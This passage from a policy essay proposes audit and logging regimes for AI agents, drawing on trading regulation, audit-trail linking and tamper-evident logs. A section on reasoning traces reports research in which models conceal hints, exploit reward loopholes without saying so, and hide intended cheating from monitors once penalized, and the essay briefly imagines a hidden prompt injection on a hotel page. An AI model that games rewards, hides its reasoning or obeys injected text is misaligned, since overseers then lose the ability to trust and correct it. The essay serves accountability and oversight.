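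The 2016 version added log files. Firms would have had to keep their source code, defined to include configuration files and parameters, along with its change history and their logs, for five years. The CFTC denied that it had ever wanted routine access to code or a central store of it. To see a firm's code, its staff would need a subpoena or a new kind of order called a special call, and the commissioners would have to approve either one. The CFTC wanted the special call because subpoenas are typically used to investigate suspected lawbreaking, while its market staff might need to understand a disruption in which nobody had broken the law.

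That reasoning fits agents well, because many of their failures will involve no offense. But under the revision, firms had to keep logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business, so a firm that logged nothing would have complied. Trading firms had other reasons to log, including audit trail requirements at various exchanges. Most companies that run agents have no such requirement, so a rule of this kind would suit agents badly, favoring the companies that record least.

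The CFTC voted 2-1 to publish the revision. Giancarlo (2016) pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the agency could already subpoena code. The code's owner can challenge a subpoena's scope and timing, or claim legal privilege, but could not have contested a special call. The special call would also have been no faster, since both required a vote. The Futures Industry Association made the same argument in Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) explains that code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset.

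Giancarlo also doubted that the CFTC could keep code safe. A former employee of a federal banking regulator had recently taken thousands of files on two thumb drives and couldn't find them again. The CFTC had suggested that its staff might examine code on the firm's premises or on computers with no network connection, but it hadn't put either safeguard in the text of the rule. He thought the rule should have included both, along with a promise to return the code afterwards. The CFTC replied that federal law already punishes officials who disclose trade secrets with fines and prison, which deters leaks by officials but does little to stop hackers.

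In 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw its entire proposal for regulating automated trading. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rules out forcing market participants to hand over source code without a subpoena. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest deserved another look.

He had a point, because the withdrawal also dropped a requirement that some of the critics supported. The Managed Funds Association, a hedge fund trade group, opposed a "repository" but accepted a requirement to preserve code and its change history. The dispute was mostly about who could see the code and on what terms. A subpoena can still obtain code after the withdrawal, but only what a firm has kept. Anyone drafting a rule for agents would do well to settle the duty to preserve prompts, settings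 and versions separately from access, so that the duty survives if the access provisions fail.

### Naming the algorithm without opening it

European rules require much less than Regulation AT did. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), trading venues must record, for every order, which person or algorithm at the member firm was responsible for the investment decision and which for executing it. Venues keep these records for five years and give them to regulators on request. The records identify the algorithm by an identification code, and the firm keeps the source code.

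*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) applies the same idea to reports of completed trades. It says that an algorithm that makes investment decisions needs a unique and consistent identifier because it may be responsible for market abuse. With these identifiers, a regulator who finds a run of suspicious cancellations can check whether one algorithm produced them all and what else it did that month. The regulator can then question the firm about that algorithm instead of asking for everything.

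The identifiers seem to have caused far less trouble than Regulation AT. In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority proposed no changes to either standard. It wanted to review the overlapping reporting systems as a whole, and Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) notes an interim report on simplification in May 2026.

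Identifiers for agents would need two changes. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in executing a trade, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand, and report that one. Agent B's choice of hotel depended on a model, a prompt, a set of permissions and Company A's garbled instruction, so a record that named only one would omit the others. An agent record should therefore list every component that could have affected the action. Each identifier must also change whenever its component does. If Company B edits its prompt on Tuesday and still calls it "hotel-prompt", anyone who relies on the name will wrongly assume that Monday's and Wednesday's bookings used the same prompt.

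### Whether a reasoning trace contains the real reason

Experiments suggest that an investigator who wants to know why Agent B released the cheaper room should read its reasoning trace but only partly trust it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces mention hints that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it or question metadata that contained it. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

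The same team also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned points for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six setups, they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

These figures allow a rough calculation for the hotel. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the commission line made Agent B choose Hotel 3, and then finds that the trace never mentions commission. Assume that the agent would mention the line 25% of the time if it had mattered, and never if it hadn't. The chance that the line was responsible is then (0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1), or about 43%, so the investigator has learned very little from the omission. A trace that did mention commission would be much stronger evidence.

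Reasoning traces were more useful in work on OpenAI's coding agents, including the one from the previous section that cheated by skipping tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used a second model to look for this kind of cheating. The second model caught 60% of cases when it saw only the agent's actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

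The results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can take a hint without writing anything about it, but it is hard to plan complicated cheating without working it out in text. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behavior, so that the models had to reason their way through it, and the evidence then appeared in the trace. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. If this is right, a trace should be fairly good evidence about a fraud that took an agent thirty steps, but poor evidence about a slight preference for one hotel or bias against a job applicant.

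All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages will be different for current ones. They could be higher or lower, because more capable models can do more without writing it down, but developers have also had time to work on the problem.

Training can also make traces less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalized their agent for traces that revealed an intention to cheat, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. If regulators fined companies for alarming sentences in their agents' traces, companies would have a reason to train those sentences away, and the traces would reveal less. It would be safer to penalize companies for what their agents did and use the traces to help explain those actions.

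### Why developers withhold raw traces

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw traces from users and showed them a summary instead. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company's announcement, cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. Training the model to polish its traces could make them less useful for monitoring, so OpenAI wanted to leave them unpolished, and it didn't want to show unpolished traces to the public.

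Developers have reason to worry about disclosing reasoning traces, because a rival can train its own model on them. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. Anthropic showed raw traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then began summarizing long traces with Claude 4 in May 2025. It said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary.

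None of these reasons rules out keeping the traces or showing one to an investigator under a duty of confidence. A rival needs traces in bulk, while an investigator usually needs only the few from one incident. Keeping traces secret from the public may also protect the evidence, since a developer that never shows them to customers has less reason to tidy them up.

The trade-secret case for withholding system prompts is weaker than for withholding traces or trading code. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the South Africa incident of May 2025. Neither company seems to have been harmed by this. Some prompts do contain things worth protecting, such as Company B's commission policy, the rules a bank's agent uses to spot fraud, which criminals could use to avoid detection, or personal data. But a company that wants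 to keep a prompt from an investigator should have to explain what in it is secret, just as the SEC left it to the exchanges to justify excluding spoken orders.

### Five ways to disclose less than everything

There are several compromises between publishing a prompt or a trace and refusing to show it to anyone. The table applies them to Company B's system prompt.

| Arrangement | What a verifier can establish | What the verifier still can't establish |
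|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers only | Which version the records name for each booking, which other bookings share it, and when it changed | What the prompt contained |
| Commitment now, disclosure on request | That the prompt handed over later is the one Company B committed to | Anything about the content, if Company B refuses or has lost the text |
| Escrow with an independent party | The content, even if Company B deletes its copy or goes bankrupt | Whether Company B deposited the prompt it really used |
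| Inspection at Company B's offices | The content, and how the agent behaves when somebody changes the prompt | Whether Company B showed the inspector everything |
| Summary | What Company B was prepared to state | What the summary left out |

Version identifiers are easy to record and reveal almost nothing confidential, so there is little reason to leave them out. They can also help trace a problem to its source. If complaints about expensive hotels jumped from 2 a week to 40 after version 41 of the prompt replaced version 40, an investigator would know to look at what changed between the two versions, even without having read either.

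A commitment is a fingerprint of the prompt, such as a hash, that Company B gives to an outsider when it puts the prompt into use. It prevents Company B from writing a more innocent prompt after a complaint and passing it off as the original. For short settings, Company B should append a long random number to the setting before computing the fingerprint and keep that number secret until disclosure. Otherwise an outsider could discover Company B's minimum commission by computing the fingerprint for 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until one matched.

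A commitment is weakest at disclosure, when Company B can say it has lost the text. A rule could let a court or regulator presume the worst about a prompt that a company committed to and then failed to produce.

Escrow avoids the problem by giving a copy to a third party. Software buyers have long used it to ensure they can get a program's source code if the seller goes out of business. Prompts and settings are small files, so storage would cost very little. But an escrow agent that held the prompts of a thousand companies would be an attractive target, a concern critics also had about a store of trading code. Encryption would reduce the risk if the escrow agent held the files and someone else held the key.

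Something close to this arrangement already exists for raw reasoning traces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered business customers encrypted traces that the customer's software can store and send back to continue a task, but that the customer can't read. They built this for technical and privacy reasons, but it also lets a deployer keep an encrypted copy of its agent's trace and later ask the developer to decrypt it in front of an investigator. That works only if the developer still has the key, so a rule would have to require developers to keep it.

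Inspection on the premises, the safeguard that Giancarlo asked for in his dissent, has an added advantage for agents because the inspector can run the agent again. Suppose she replays the Vienna booking 200 times with the recorded replies from the hotels, and deletes the commission line from the prompt in half of the runs. If Agent B picks Hotel 3 in 70 of the 100 runs with the line and in 5 of the 100 without it, the line very probably affects the choice, whatever the trace contains. Chen and colleagues used this method to find out whether a hint had changed an answer. It needs many runs because a model's output is usually partly random.

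For a replay, the inspector needs the exact prompt, the tool definitions, the hotels' replies and the same version of the model. The model version could be the hardest to get, since developers regularly retire old ones. She also needs some expertise and a secure place to work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still list secure access for independent third parties as a research priority for evaluating AI systems. Because the inspector can't publish the prompt, everyone else has to trust her report of the result.

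Summaries are the weakest evidence of the five. If Company B states that its agent ranks hotels "by price and guest rating", anyone who hasn't seen the prompt can't tell that the summary leaves out commission. A model summarizing a reasoning trace can also drop details, and the original trace may already have left out the real reason. A summary has some value if the company has to sign it, because a false one could later count against the company.

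For most deployments, a sensible minimum would be version identifiers in every record, a commitment to each new version of the prompt and settings, and a duty to keep the text. Escrow and inspection could be justified for agents that handle large sums or make decisions about people's jobs and benefits, but probably not for a low-stakes hotel agent.

All of this assumes that Company B has the material. If it rents its model from a developer, it has the prompt but neither the model nor a readable trace. Trading firms had the same problem with software they bought from vendors. The CFTC's 2016 proposal would have accepted a vendor's certificate for testing, but would still have made the trading firm responsible for producing code it had never seen. Vendors said they wouldn't share their code, and one trade group predicted that they would stop selling to regulated firms. The SEC's approach to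 port-level settings is the better precedent here. Company B should be responsible for reporting its prompt and permissions, and the developer for reporting the model version and the trace, so that each reports what it has.

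## Linking records across agents, firms and clocks

If each company records only its own part of a task, an investigator needs a way to link those records. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) links the records of securities orders that pass through several firms.

### How the CAT joins reports from different firms

Suppose a customer asks Broker X to buy 500 shares. Broker X passes the order to Broker Y, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm gives the order its own number (X-71, Y-903 and E-4410), and these numbers alone don't show that the records refer to the same order. The firms therefore also report a number for each handover. Broker X reports that it sent X-71 out as R-5, and Broker Y reports that R-5 arrived and became Y-903. Broker Y then reports that it sent Y-903 out as R-88, and the exchange reports that R-88 became E-4410.

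The CAT's operator matches the handover numbers, a method the SEC calls a "daisy chain approach", and gives every event in the chain the same CAT-Order-ID. A regulator who searches for that identifier gets the order's whole history, including any smaller orders that a broker split it into.

This works only if neighboring reports share a field specific enough to identify the order. If the two brokers had reported just the stock, the size and the time to the second, an investigator couldn't tell this order from another for 500 shares of the same stock in the same second. The older data sources sometimes shared no such field.

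The operator works to a fixed timetable, counted from the day of the trade.

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Firms send their reports |
| Day 1, noon | The operator tells firms about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators get corrected and linked data |

The operator used to link orders provisionally on the evening of day 1 as well. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended this daily practice. The change should save $2 million to $3 million a year, and the SROs had said they didn't need the provisional links. Regulators can still request them, for example after a crash, at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $12,000 per request.

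### Late reports

A missing report splits an order's history. If Broker Y fails to report that it sent Y-903 out as R-88, the operator has one fragment that ends at Broker Y and another that begins at the exchange, each with its own CAT-Order-ID. When the report arrives weeks later, the operator has to repair the history. It used to attach a late report to only one fragment. It now attaches the report to both and keeps a map of which fragments belong together, so a single order can have several CAT-Order-IDs.

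The SROs told the SEC that firms had reported only 0.82% of events late over the past year, and that only 0.07% of events needed this kind of repair. But the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and 0.07% of that is about 108 billion. Firms submitted 94.2% of repairs and corrections more than 60 days after the trade.

The SROs wanted to stop relinking anything that arrived after 8 a.m. on day 4. The SEC refused, because even a small share of broken links can distort an analysis if they involve important trades. Stopping would have saved only $1.5 million to $2 million a year more than the cuts the SEC had already allowed. The operator must still relink late reports at least once a quarter, for trades from the previous three years.

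### Orders that combine several customers

Brokers often combine customers' orders. Suppose three customers want 500, 300 and 200 shares of the same stock. The broker sends out one order for 1,000 shares in its own name, buys 400 at $20.00 and 600 at $20.10, and charges each customer the average price of $20.06 a share. The CAT plan requires a link between the combined order and the three customers' orders. But at some brokers, one system receives customers' orders and another sends orders to the market, and the two have no direct connection.

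The Financial Information Forum warned that if the SEC enforced the requirement, these brokers would have three bad choices: submit many reports that the CAT would reject and nobody could repair, give up common ways of trading, or leave the events out. The SEC's *Order Extending Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2026) extends an exemption that the agency first granted in December 2020 until January 31, 2028.

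Brokers must still report the combined orders, so an investigator can find the order for 1,000 shares but may be unable to establish whose it was. That would be a serious gap if she suspected the broker of giving a favored customer the 400 cheaper shares.

The CAT NMS Plan's *01.28.26 Release Plan Transaction* (2026), a schedule of changes to the reporting system, lists new codes planned for June 2026 for reporting combined options orders that have no such link. Without a code, a blank field could mean either that no link exists or that the broker forgot to report it.

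### How far clocks can disagree

Investigators can work out the sequence of events within a chain of handovers without clocks, because an order must be sent before it is received. For events in different chains, they depend on clocks. According to Legis1, the SEC's November 2026 proposal would require most business clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, and clocks used only for manual order events and allocation reports to be within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep logs of the checks for at least three years.

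If two firms' clocks can each be off by 50 milliseconds, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if their recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. Suppose Broker X's clock shows 10:00:00.000 when a large customer order arrives, and Broker Y's clock shows 10:00:00.080 when Broker Y buys the same stock for itself. Broker Y appears to have bought after the order arrived, perhaps because someone leaked it. But the order could have arrived as late as 10:00:00.050, and Broker Y could have bought as early as 10:00:00.030, 20 milliseconds before the order arrived. For two manual events, the recorded times have to be more than two seconds apart.

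Stricter limits on clock error make it easier to tell which of two events came first. Under EU standards adopted in 2016, high-frequency traders had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) of standard time, and most other electronic traders within one millisecond. The order of events in two high-frequency traders' records was therefore uncertain only for events up to 0.2 milliseconds apart. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reports that the 2016 CAT plan also required American exchanges to keep within 100 microseconds, but that many people involved thought regulators should have set a stricter limit.

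Looser clocks are usually enough for agents, because many take a second or more between steps. But suppose the traveler who wanted a room in Vienna had changed her mind. Company A's log records Agent A sending the cancellation at 09:00:30.4, and Company B's log records Agent B paying for the room at 09:00:31.0. The cancellation clearly came first if each clock is accurate to within 50 milliseconds, but if each may be off by a second, either event could have come first.

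Even then, it would be unfair to blame Agent B for ignoring a message that hadn't reached it. The message's arrival and Agent B's action both happen at Company B, so their order can be checked using a single clock, provided that Company B logs the messages its agent receives as well as the actions it takes. Numbering the entries in sequence would also show the order of events from the same second, such as Agent B's holds at Hotel 2 and Hotel 3 at 09:00:12.

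Matching records of messages can show how far apart two clocks are. Suppose Company A records sending a task at 10:00:05.0, and Company B records receiving it at 10:00:02.0. Company B's clock must be at least 3 seconds behind Company A's. If Company B then records sending its reply at 10:00:30.0 and Company A records receiving it at 10:00:33.5, the difference can't be more than 3.5 seconds. An investigator can add 3 to 3.5 seconds to Company B's times, as long as the records weren't falsified and the clocks didn't drift much in between. For most agents, logging both ends of every message would probably be more useful than buying better clocks.

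### Identifiers for tasks and agents

The CAT's operator adds the common identifier after the firms have reported. Agents have no such operator, so they have to pass the identifier along with the task. Software engineers already do this with trace identifiers to find faults in systems with many programs. The first program to handle a request creates the identifier, and every later program records it in its own log and passes it on. An agent could do the same when it gives part of a task to a sub-agent or sends a request to a service.

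A trace identifier covers a single task, so an investigator who wants to know whether the same agent has caused trouble elsewhere needs an identifier that lasts longer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for "instances", each of which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. Each ID would contain a unique code and information about the instance, such as who deployed it, how it performed in safety tests and what incidents it has been involved in.

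Existing identifiers don't let services link their records of the same agent. Many services give their customers an API token, a code that a program presents with each request. The token usually identifies a user or a device to that one service, so a hotel and a payment service couldn't tell that they had dealt with the same agent. A user account doesn't distinguish between a user's sessions. Requests can include the name of the AI system, but an attacker could copy it.

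Chan and colleagues want IDs for individual sessions because two sessions of the same system can behave very differently. A user may have given harmful instructions in one session, or an attacker may have taken over only one. Recording both the session and the agent's version would help investigators most. If forty sessions overspent and all ran version 12, the version is the likely problem, whereas a single bad session suggests an attack or an odd instruction.

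They would also link an agent's ID to the IDs of the agents it creates. In their example, a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others, each targeting one person. Someone who caught one of these could follow the links back to the original agent and find the rest.

### The Vienna booking in several logs

The table shows part of the Vienna booking as three companies might have logged it. Each company uses its own numbers. Agent A created the trace identifier T-31 when the traveler gave her instruction.

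| Log | Time | Event | Own number | Trace identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 09:00:00 | The traveler asks for two nights at €400 or less in total | A-58 | T-31 |
| Company A | 09:00:05 | Agent A sends the task to Agent B | A-58 | T-31 |
| Company B | 09:00:05 | Agent B receives "max €400" | B-214 | T-31 |
| Company B | 09:00:25 | Agent B releases the €396 room | B-214 | T-31 |
| Company B | 09:00:31 | Agent B pays €620 for Hotel 3 | B-214 | T-31 |
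| Payment service | 09:00:31 | The service charges €620 | P-9 | T-31 |
| Company A | 09:00:33 | Agent A receives "Room booked" | A-58 | T-31 |

An investigator who starts with the charge on the traveler's card can search all three logs for T-31 and find the limit she set, the limit Agent B received and the cheaper room it gave up.

If Company B's log didn't include T-31, nothing would link A-58 to B-214 directly, and the investigator would have to match the logs by time and amount. Suppose Agent B booked two €620 rooms at Hotel 3 in that minute, one after a "max €400" message and one after a "max €700" message, and the messages arrived a second apart. Company A says it sent the €400 message. Company B says the traveler's booking followed the €700 message, so its agent stayed within the limit. If each clock may be off by a second, the timestamps can't show which company is right. The hotel's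 guest list might, but then the case depends on a fourth company's records.

A trace identifier copied into every entry also handles missing entries better than the CAT's chain. If one entry is missing, the others can still be linked by T-31, whereas a gap in a chain splits it in two. T-31 alone doesn't show which step led to which. That hardly matters with two agents, but if Agent B had used five sub-agents, each entry would also need the number of the entry that caused it.

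Several companies receive the trace identifier and could use it to combine what they know about the traveler. The identifier should therefore be randomly generated for each task, so that it reveals nothing about her and can't be used to link this trip to her next one.

### Records of delegated authority

An investigator who can follow a task from agent to agent also needs to know what each agent had permission to do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on this problem. They think every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within the authority that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

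Authority can be described as passing from the user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the service that carries out the action. In a well-built system, no party can pass on more authority than it received. An investigator can check this if each delegation record includes who granted the authority, who received it, the task, the limits and the expiry time.

The booking fails this check at the first handover, which omitted the words "in total". If Agent B read €400 as the limit per night, its spending authority doubled to €800 before it acted. Separate fields for the amount, the currency and what the limit covers would have prevented the misunderstanding, or at least made it easy for software to detect.

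Checking each delegation chain separately isn't always enough. Suppose Agent B had let two sub-agents spend up to €400 each. Neither received more than the traveler allowed, but together they could have spent €800. As Surapani and colleagues note, delegation can branch and merge, so a checker has to add up all the branches' limits.

They also separate the path of authority from the path of information. Suppose Hotel 3's web page had contained hidden text telling agents to cancel their other reservations. Agent B had permission to release rooms, so a record of authority would look normal. The investigator would also need a link from the release to the page that prompted it. Agents often can't identify with certainty which of the things they read led to an action, but the log can at least list what they had read by then.

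### One agent acting for several people

Agents can combine tasks much as brokers combine orders. Suppose Agent B gets a group rate by booking rooms for three travelers at once, and makes one payment of €1,260. The travelers set limits of €400, €500 and €700. Each room costs €420, which is €20 over the first traveler's limit, even though the total is well below the combined limit of €1,600. A payment record that named only one traveler, or none, would hide the overspend.

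The record should instead list the trace identifier of each traveler's task with that traveler's share of the cost. Companies that are still building their agents can do this from the start and avoid the brokers' problem of connecting systems that were built separately. If a company can't make the link, its record should include a code indicating this, like the planned CAT codes for options orders.

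An agent's work is harder to divide up when it takes instructions from a group, as an assistant in a team's shared chat does. Chan and colleagues define an instance partly by its initial user, which doesn't help when several team members have each changed the plan. The record of an action would have to refer to each instruction that shaped it and the person who gave that instruction.

### Who could issue the identifiers

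Trace identifiers don't need an issuing authority, because whichever company takes the user's instruction can generate a long random number. If companies created a billion random 128-bit identifiers a day for a century, the chance that any two would match would be about one in 500 billion. The companies would only have to agree on where to put the number in a message, though that may be harder than generating it. Even the CAT accepts data in several formats, and according to the SEC its operator has to spend computing power converting them.

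Agent IDs are harder because they have to be believable as well as unique. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a real one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers issue and digitally sign the IDs, with a trusted third party confirming which signing key belongs to which company. Websites already prove their identity in a similar way. To prevent reuse of a real ID, Company B could sign each whole request, including the recipient, amount and time, so that the signature wouldn't be valid for any other request.

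Services could create demand for agent IDs. Chan and colleagues propose that companies handling financial transactions limit how often agents without IDs can make requests, but not block them entirely. They point to HTTPS, the secure connection websites use, which became standard without central enforcement because browser makers and search engines pushed for it. For now, they recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact real people.

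People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. The payment service or hotel could issue one when such an agent first makes contact, but the owner could discard it after causing trouble and return with a new one. That may be acceptable for small purchases, but for large ones the service could require an ID tied to a person or company with a verified identity, much as a bank verifies customers before opening an account.

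## Showing outsiders that a log is complete and unaltered

With shared identifiers and reasonably accurate clocks, an investigator can line up Company B's records with everyone else's, but she still has only Company B's word that its log is right. Company B may have changed an entry after the traveler complained, left one out, or written a false one at 09:00:25 and kept it unchanged. Cryptography is very good at exposing changes to old entries, but it does little about omissions or entries that were false when written.

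### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from that entry's record and the previous entry's hash. The table shows this for the last four rows of the Vienna booking, using invented four-character hashes. Real hashes are usually 32 bytes long.

| Row | Record | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Agent B releases the €380 room at Hotel 1 | 4c19 | a7e2 |
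| 8 | Agent B releases the €396 room at Hotel 2 | a7e2 | 51f0 |
| 9 | Agent B pays €620 for Hotel 3 | 51f0 | d83b |
| 10 | Agent B reports "Room booked" | d83b | 0e96 |

If Company B rewrites row 8 so that Hotel 2 appears to have canceled the hold, the new text produces a different hash, say 9bd4. Row 9 still contains the original hash, 51f0, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting row 8 or swapping it with row 7 would also create a mismatch.

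A hash chain protects a log's last entry less well than earlier ones, because no later entry records its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, all except the final entry.

A more serious problem is that Company B controls the whole chain. It can change row 8 and then recompute every later hash, which takes a laptop about a second for a million entries. The chain is then valid even though row 8 is false. Digital signatures don't prevent this. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an entry. This stops anyone else from forging Company B's entries, but Company B can still sign the false row itself.

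The remedy is for someone else to hold a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint. If Company B had sent 0e96 to Company A at 09:01, Company B could still rewrite row 8, but its new chain would no longer lead to 0e96. The same mismatch would reveal a change to any earlier entry. The operator can still change entries made since the last checkpoint, so checkpoints need to be frequent. If an agent acts once a second and its operator sends a checkpoint every 100 entries, the operator has at most 100 seconds to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

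Checkpoints also stop an operator from secretly keeping two versions of a log. Company B could show one chain to the traveler and another to Hotel 2, and each would be valid when examined alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks and detected all ten with an outside checkpoint, but none without one.

A checkpoint proves that a record existed "at or before the commitment time" (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026), but not when the recorded event happened. If Company B sends its first checkpoint at 5 p.m., it could have written the whole morning's log at 4:59.

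### Proving one entry among a million

To check a single entry in a chain, an investigator has to work through all the later ones to reach the checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes this easier. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until only one hash remains. This hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

Rows 3 to 10 of the booking make eight entries. To prove that row 8 is among them, Company B gives the investigator row 8 and three hashes: one for row 7, one for rows 9 and 10 together, and one for rows 3 to 6 together. She hashes row 8, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

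Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Company B could therefore prove to the traveler that the records of her booking are in the log without showing her any other customer's records.

Web browsers already depend on this method through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) notes that the logs cover billions of certificates and can also produce consistency proofs, which show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. But these proofs can't show whether something was left out of the log. Company B can prove that row 8 is in its log, but nobody can tell from a Merkle tree whether Agent B did something else that was never recorded.

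### Who could hold the checkpoints

Whoever holds a checkpoint sees only a hash, so holding one requires no access to private data. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, whose company later printed a hash every week in the classified section of *The New York Times*. To hide a change to a record from before a given week, someone would also have had to change every library's copy of that week's newspaper.

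Today the holder could be a business partner such as Company A, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favor a public blockchain for disputes between organizations that never agreed on a neutral party. They estimate that recording a checkpoint every 100 events, for 100,000 events, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They concede that a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper when the parties have already chosen an auditor.

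Travelers will not negotiate with Company B over checkpoints. But a regulator or an industry standard could name a few acceptable timestamping services in advance, which would avoid the need for a blockchain. Someone would still have to watch for late checkpoints, since an operator could delay sending one while it altered its log.

### What the SEC's storage rule leaves out

The SEC addressed the same problem for brokers' records by regulating how they were stored. From 1997, its Rule 17a-4 let brokers keep required records electronically only on systems that could not overwrite or erase them. Many firms ran their business on ordinary databases and kept a second, unerasable copy to satisfy the rule. In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to also allow systems that permit changes, provided they keep a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion, including who made it, in enough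 detail to recreate the original record.

The alternative probably suits agent logs better, because companies will sometimes have to correct an entry or delete personal data. But neither version requires a checkpoint outside the firm. The SEC can do without one because examiners inspect brokers' systems. Most companies that run agents face no such inspections, so a rule modeled on 17a-4 would have to add the checkpoint.

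Unerasable storage also cannot preserve a record that never reaches it. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose employees had discussed business in text messages on their own phones. A firm's official archive could preserve everything it received and still contain none of those messages.

### Finding missing records through the other party

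The CAT guards against missing records mainly through two-sided reporting: both the sender and the receiver of an order must report it. If Broker X reports sending order R-5 to Broker Y, and Broker Y reports nothing, the unmatched report reveals the gap. If Broker X reports 500 shares and Broker Y reports 5,000, at least one of the reports is wrong. Two-sided reporting can't catch an event that both firms leave out, or one that only one firm reports to begin with. Investors don't report to the CAT, so if an investor phones in an order and her broker never records it, no other report will reveal the omission.

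The Futures Industry Association's group for firms that trade with their own money wants the SEC to deal with the CAT's "spiralling" costs (FIA, 2025). The SEC's concept release quotes the same group's request to end "duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges". The firms have a reasonable case, since the exchange already has an exact copy of every order it receives. But if this reporting ended, regulators would lose an independent check on the exchange and the ability to find orders that a broker thinks it sent but the exchange never got.

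The SEC has asked whether two-sided reporting is materially more accurate and which investigations depend on it. SIFMA and the Financial Information Forum told it that two-sided reporting might have worked better if brokers had drawn their reports from the systems that exchange order messages rather than from downstream "ticket" systems. The Financial Information Forum has also asked the SEC to consider equivalent relief for brokers whenever it relieves exchanges of a duty. If both sides stopped reporting the same handover, no copy would be left. The SEC's November proposal would leave the reported data largely unchanged, so two-sided reporting will probably last for some time.

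For agents, the equivalent would be to compare the deployer's log with the log of the service the agent acted on. Suppose Company B leaves row 8 out of its log from the start. Its hash chain and checkpoints will still pass verification, because they never included row 8. But Hotel 2's log contains a release from Agent B at 09:00:25, so comparing the two logs reveals the omission.

| Company B's log | Service's log | Possible explanations |
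|---|---|---|
| No entry | Entry | Company B left it out, the agent acted outside the logged route, or somebody else used the account |
| Entry | No entry | The request never arrived, the service lost its record, or Company B invented the action |
| Entry | Different entry | Either side made a mistake or falsified its entry |
| No entry | No entry | Nothing happened, or neither side recorded it |

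A mismatch starts an inquiry but doesn't show who is at fault. Actions that stay inside Company B, such as reading its own customer files, can't be matched unless a separate system there keeps its own log. Companies wouldn't need a national database like the CAT to compare logs. They could each keep their own and compare them after a complaint or when an auditor asks for a sample.

### How many records to check

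If a fraction f of an agent's actions is missing from the log and an auditor checks n actions, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For example, if 1% are missing, the chance that 300 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor then has about a 95% chance of catching the problem.

This calculation assumes that the auditor chooses at random from a list that includes the missing actions, so she must start from the services' records. A sample from Company B's own log could show that recorded actions happened but could not reveal an omission. The calculation also assumes that she recognizes a missing record whenever she checks for one, and that the sample is small compared with the whole list. Finally, Company B must not be able to add entries once it knows which actions she will check, so it should hand over a checkpoint before she draws the sample.

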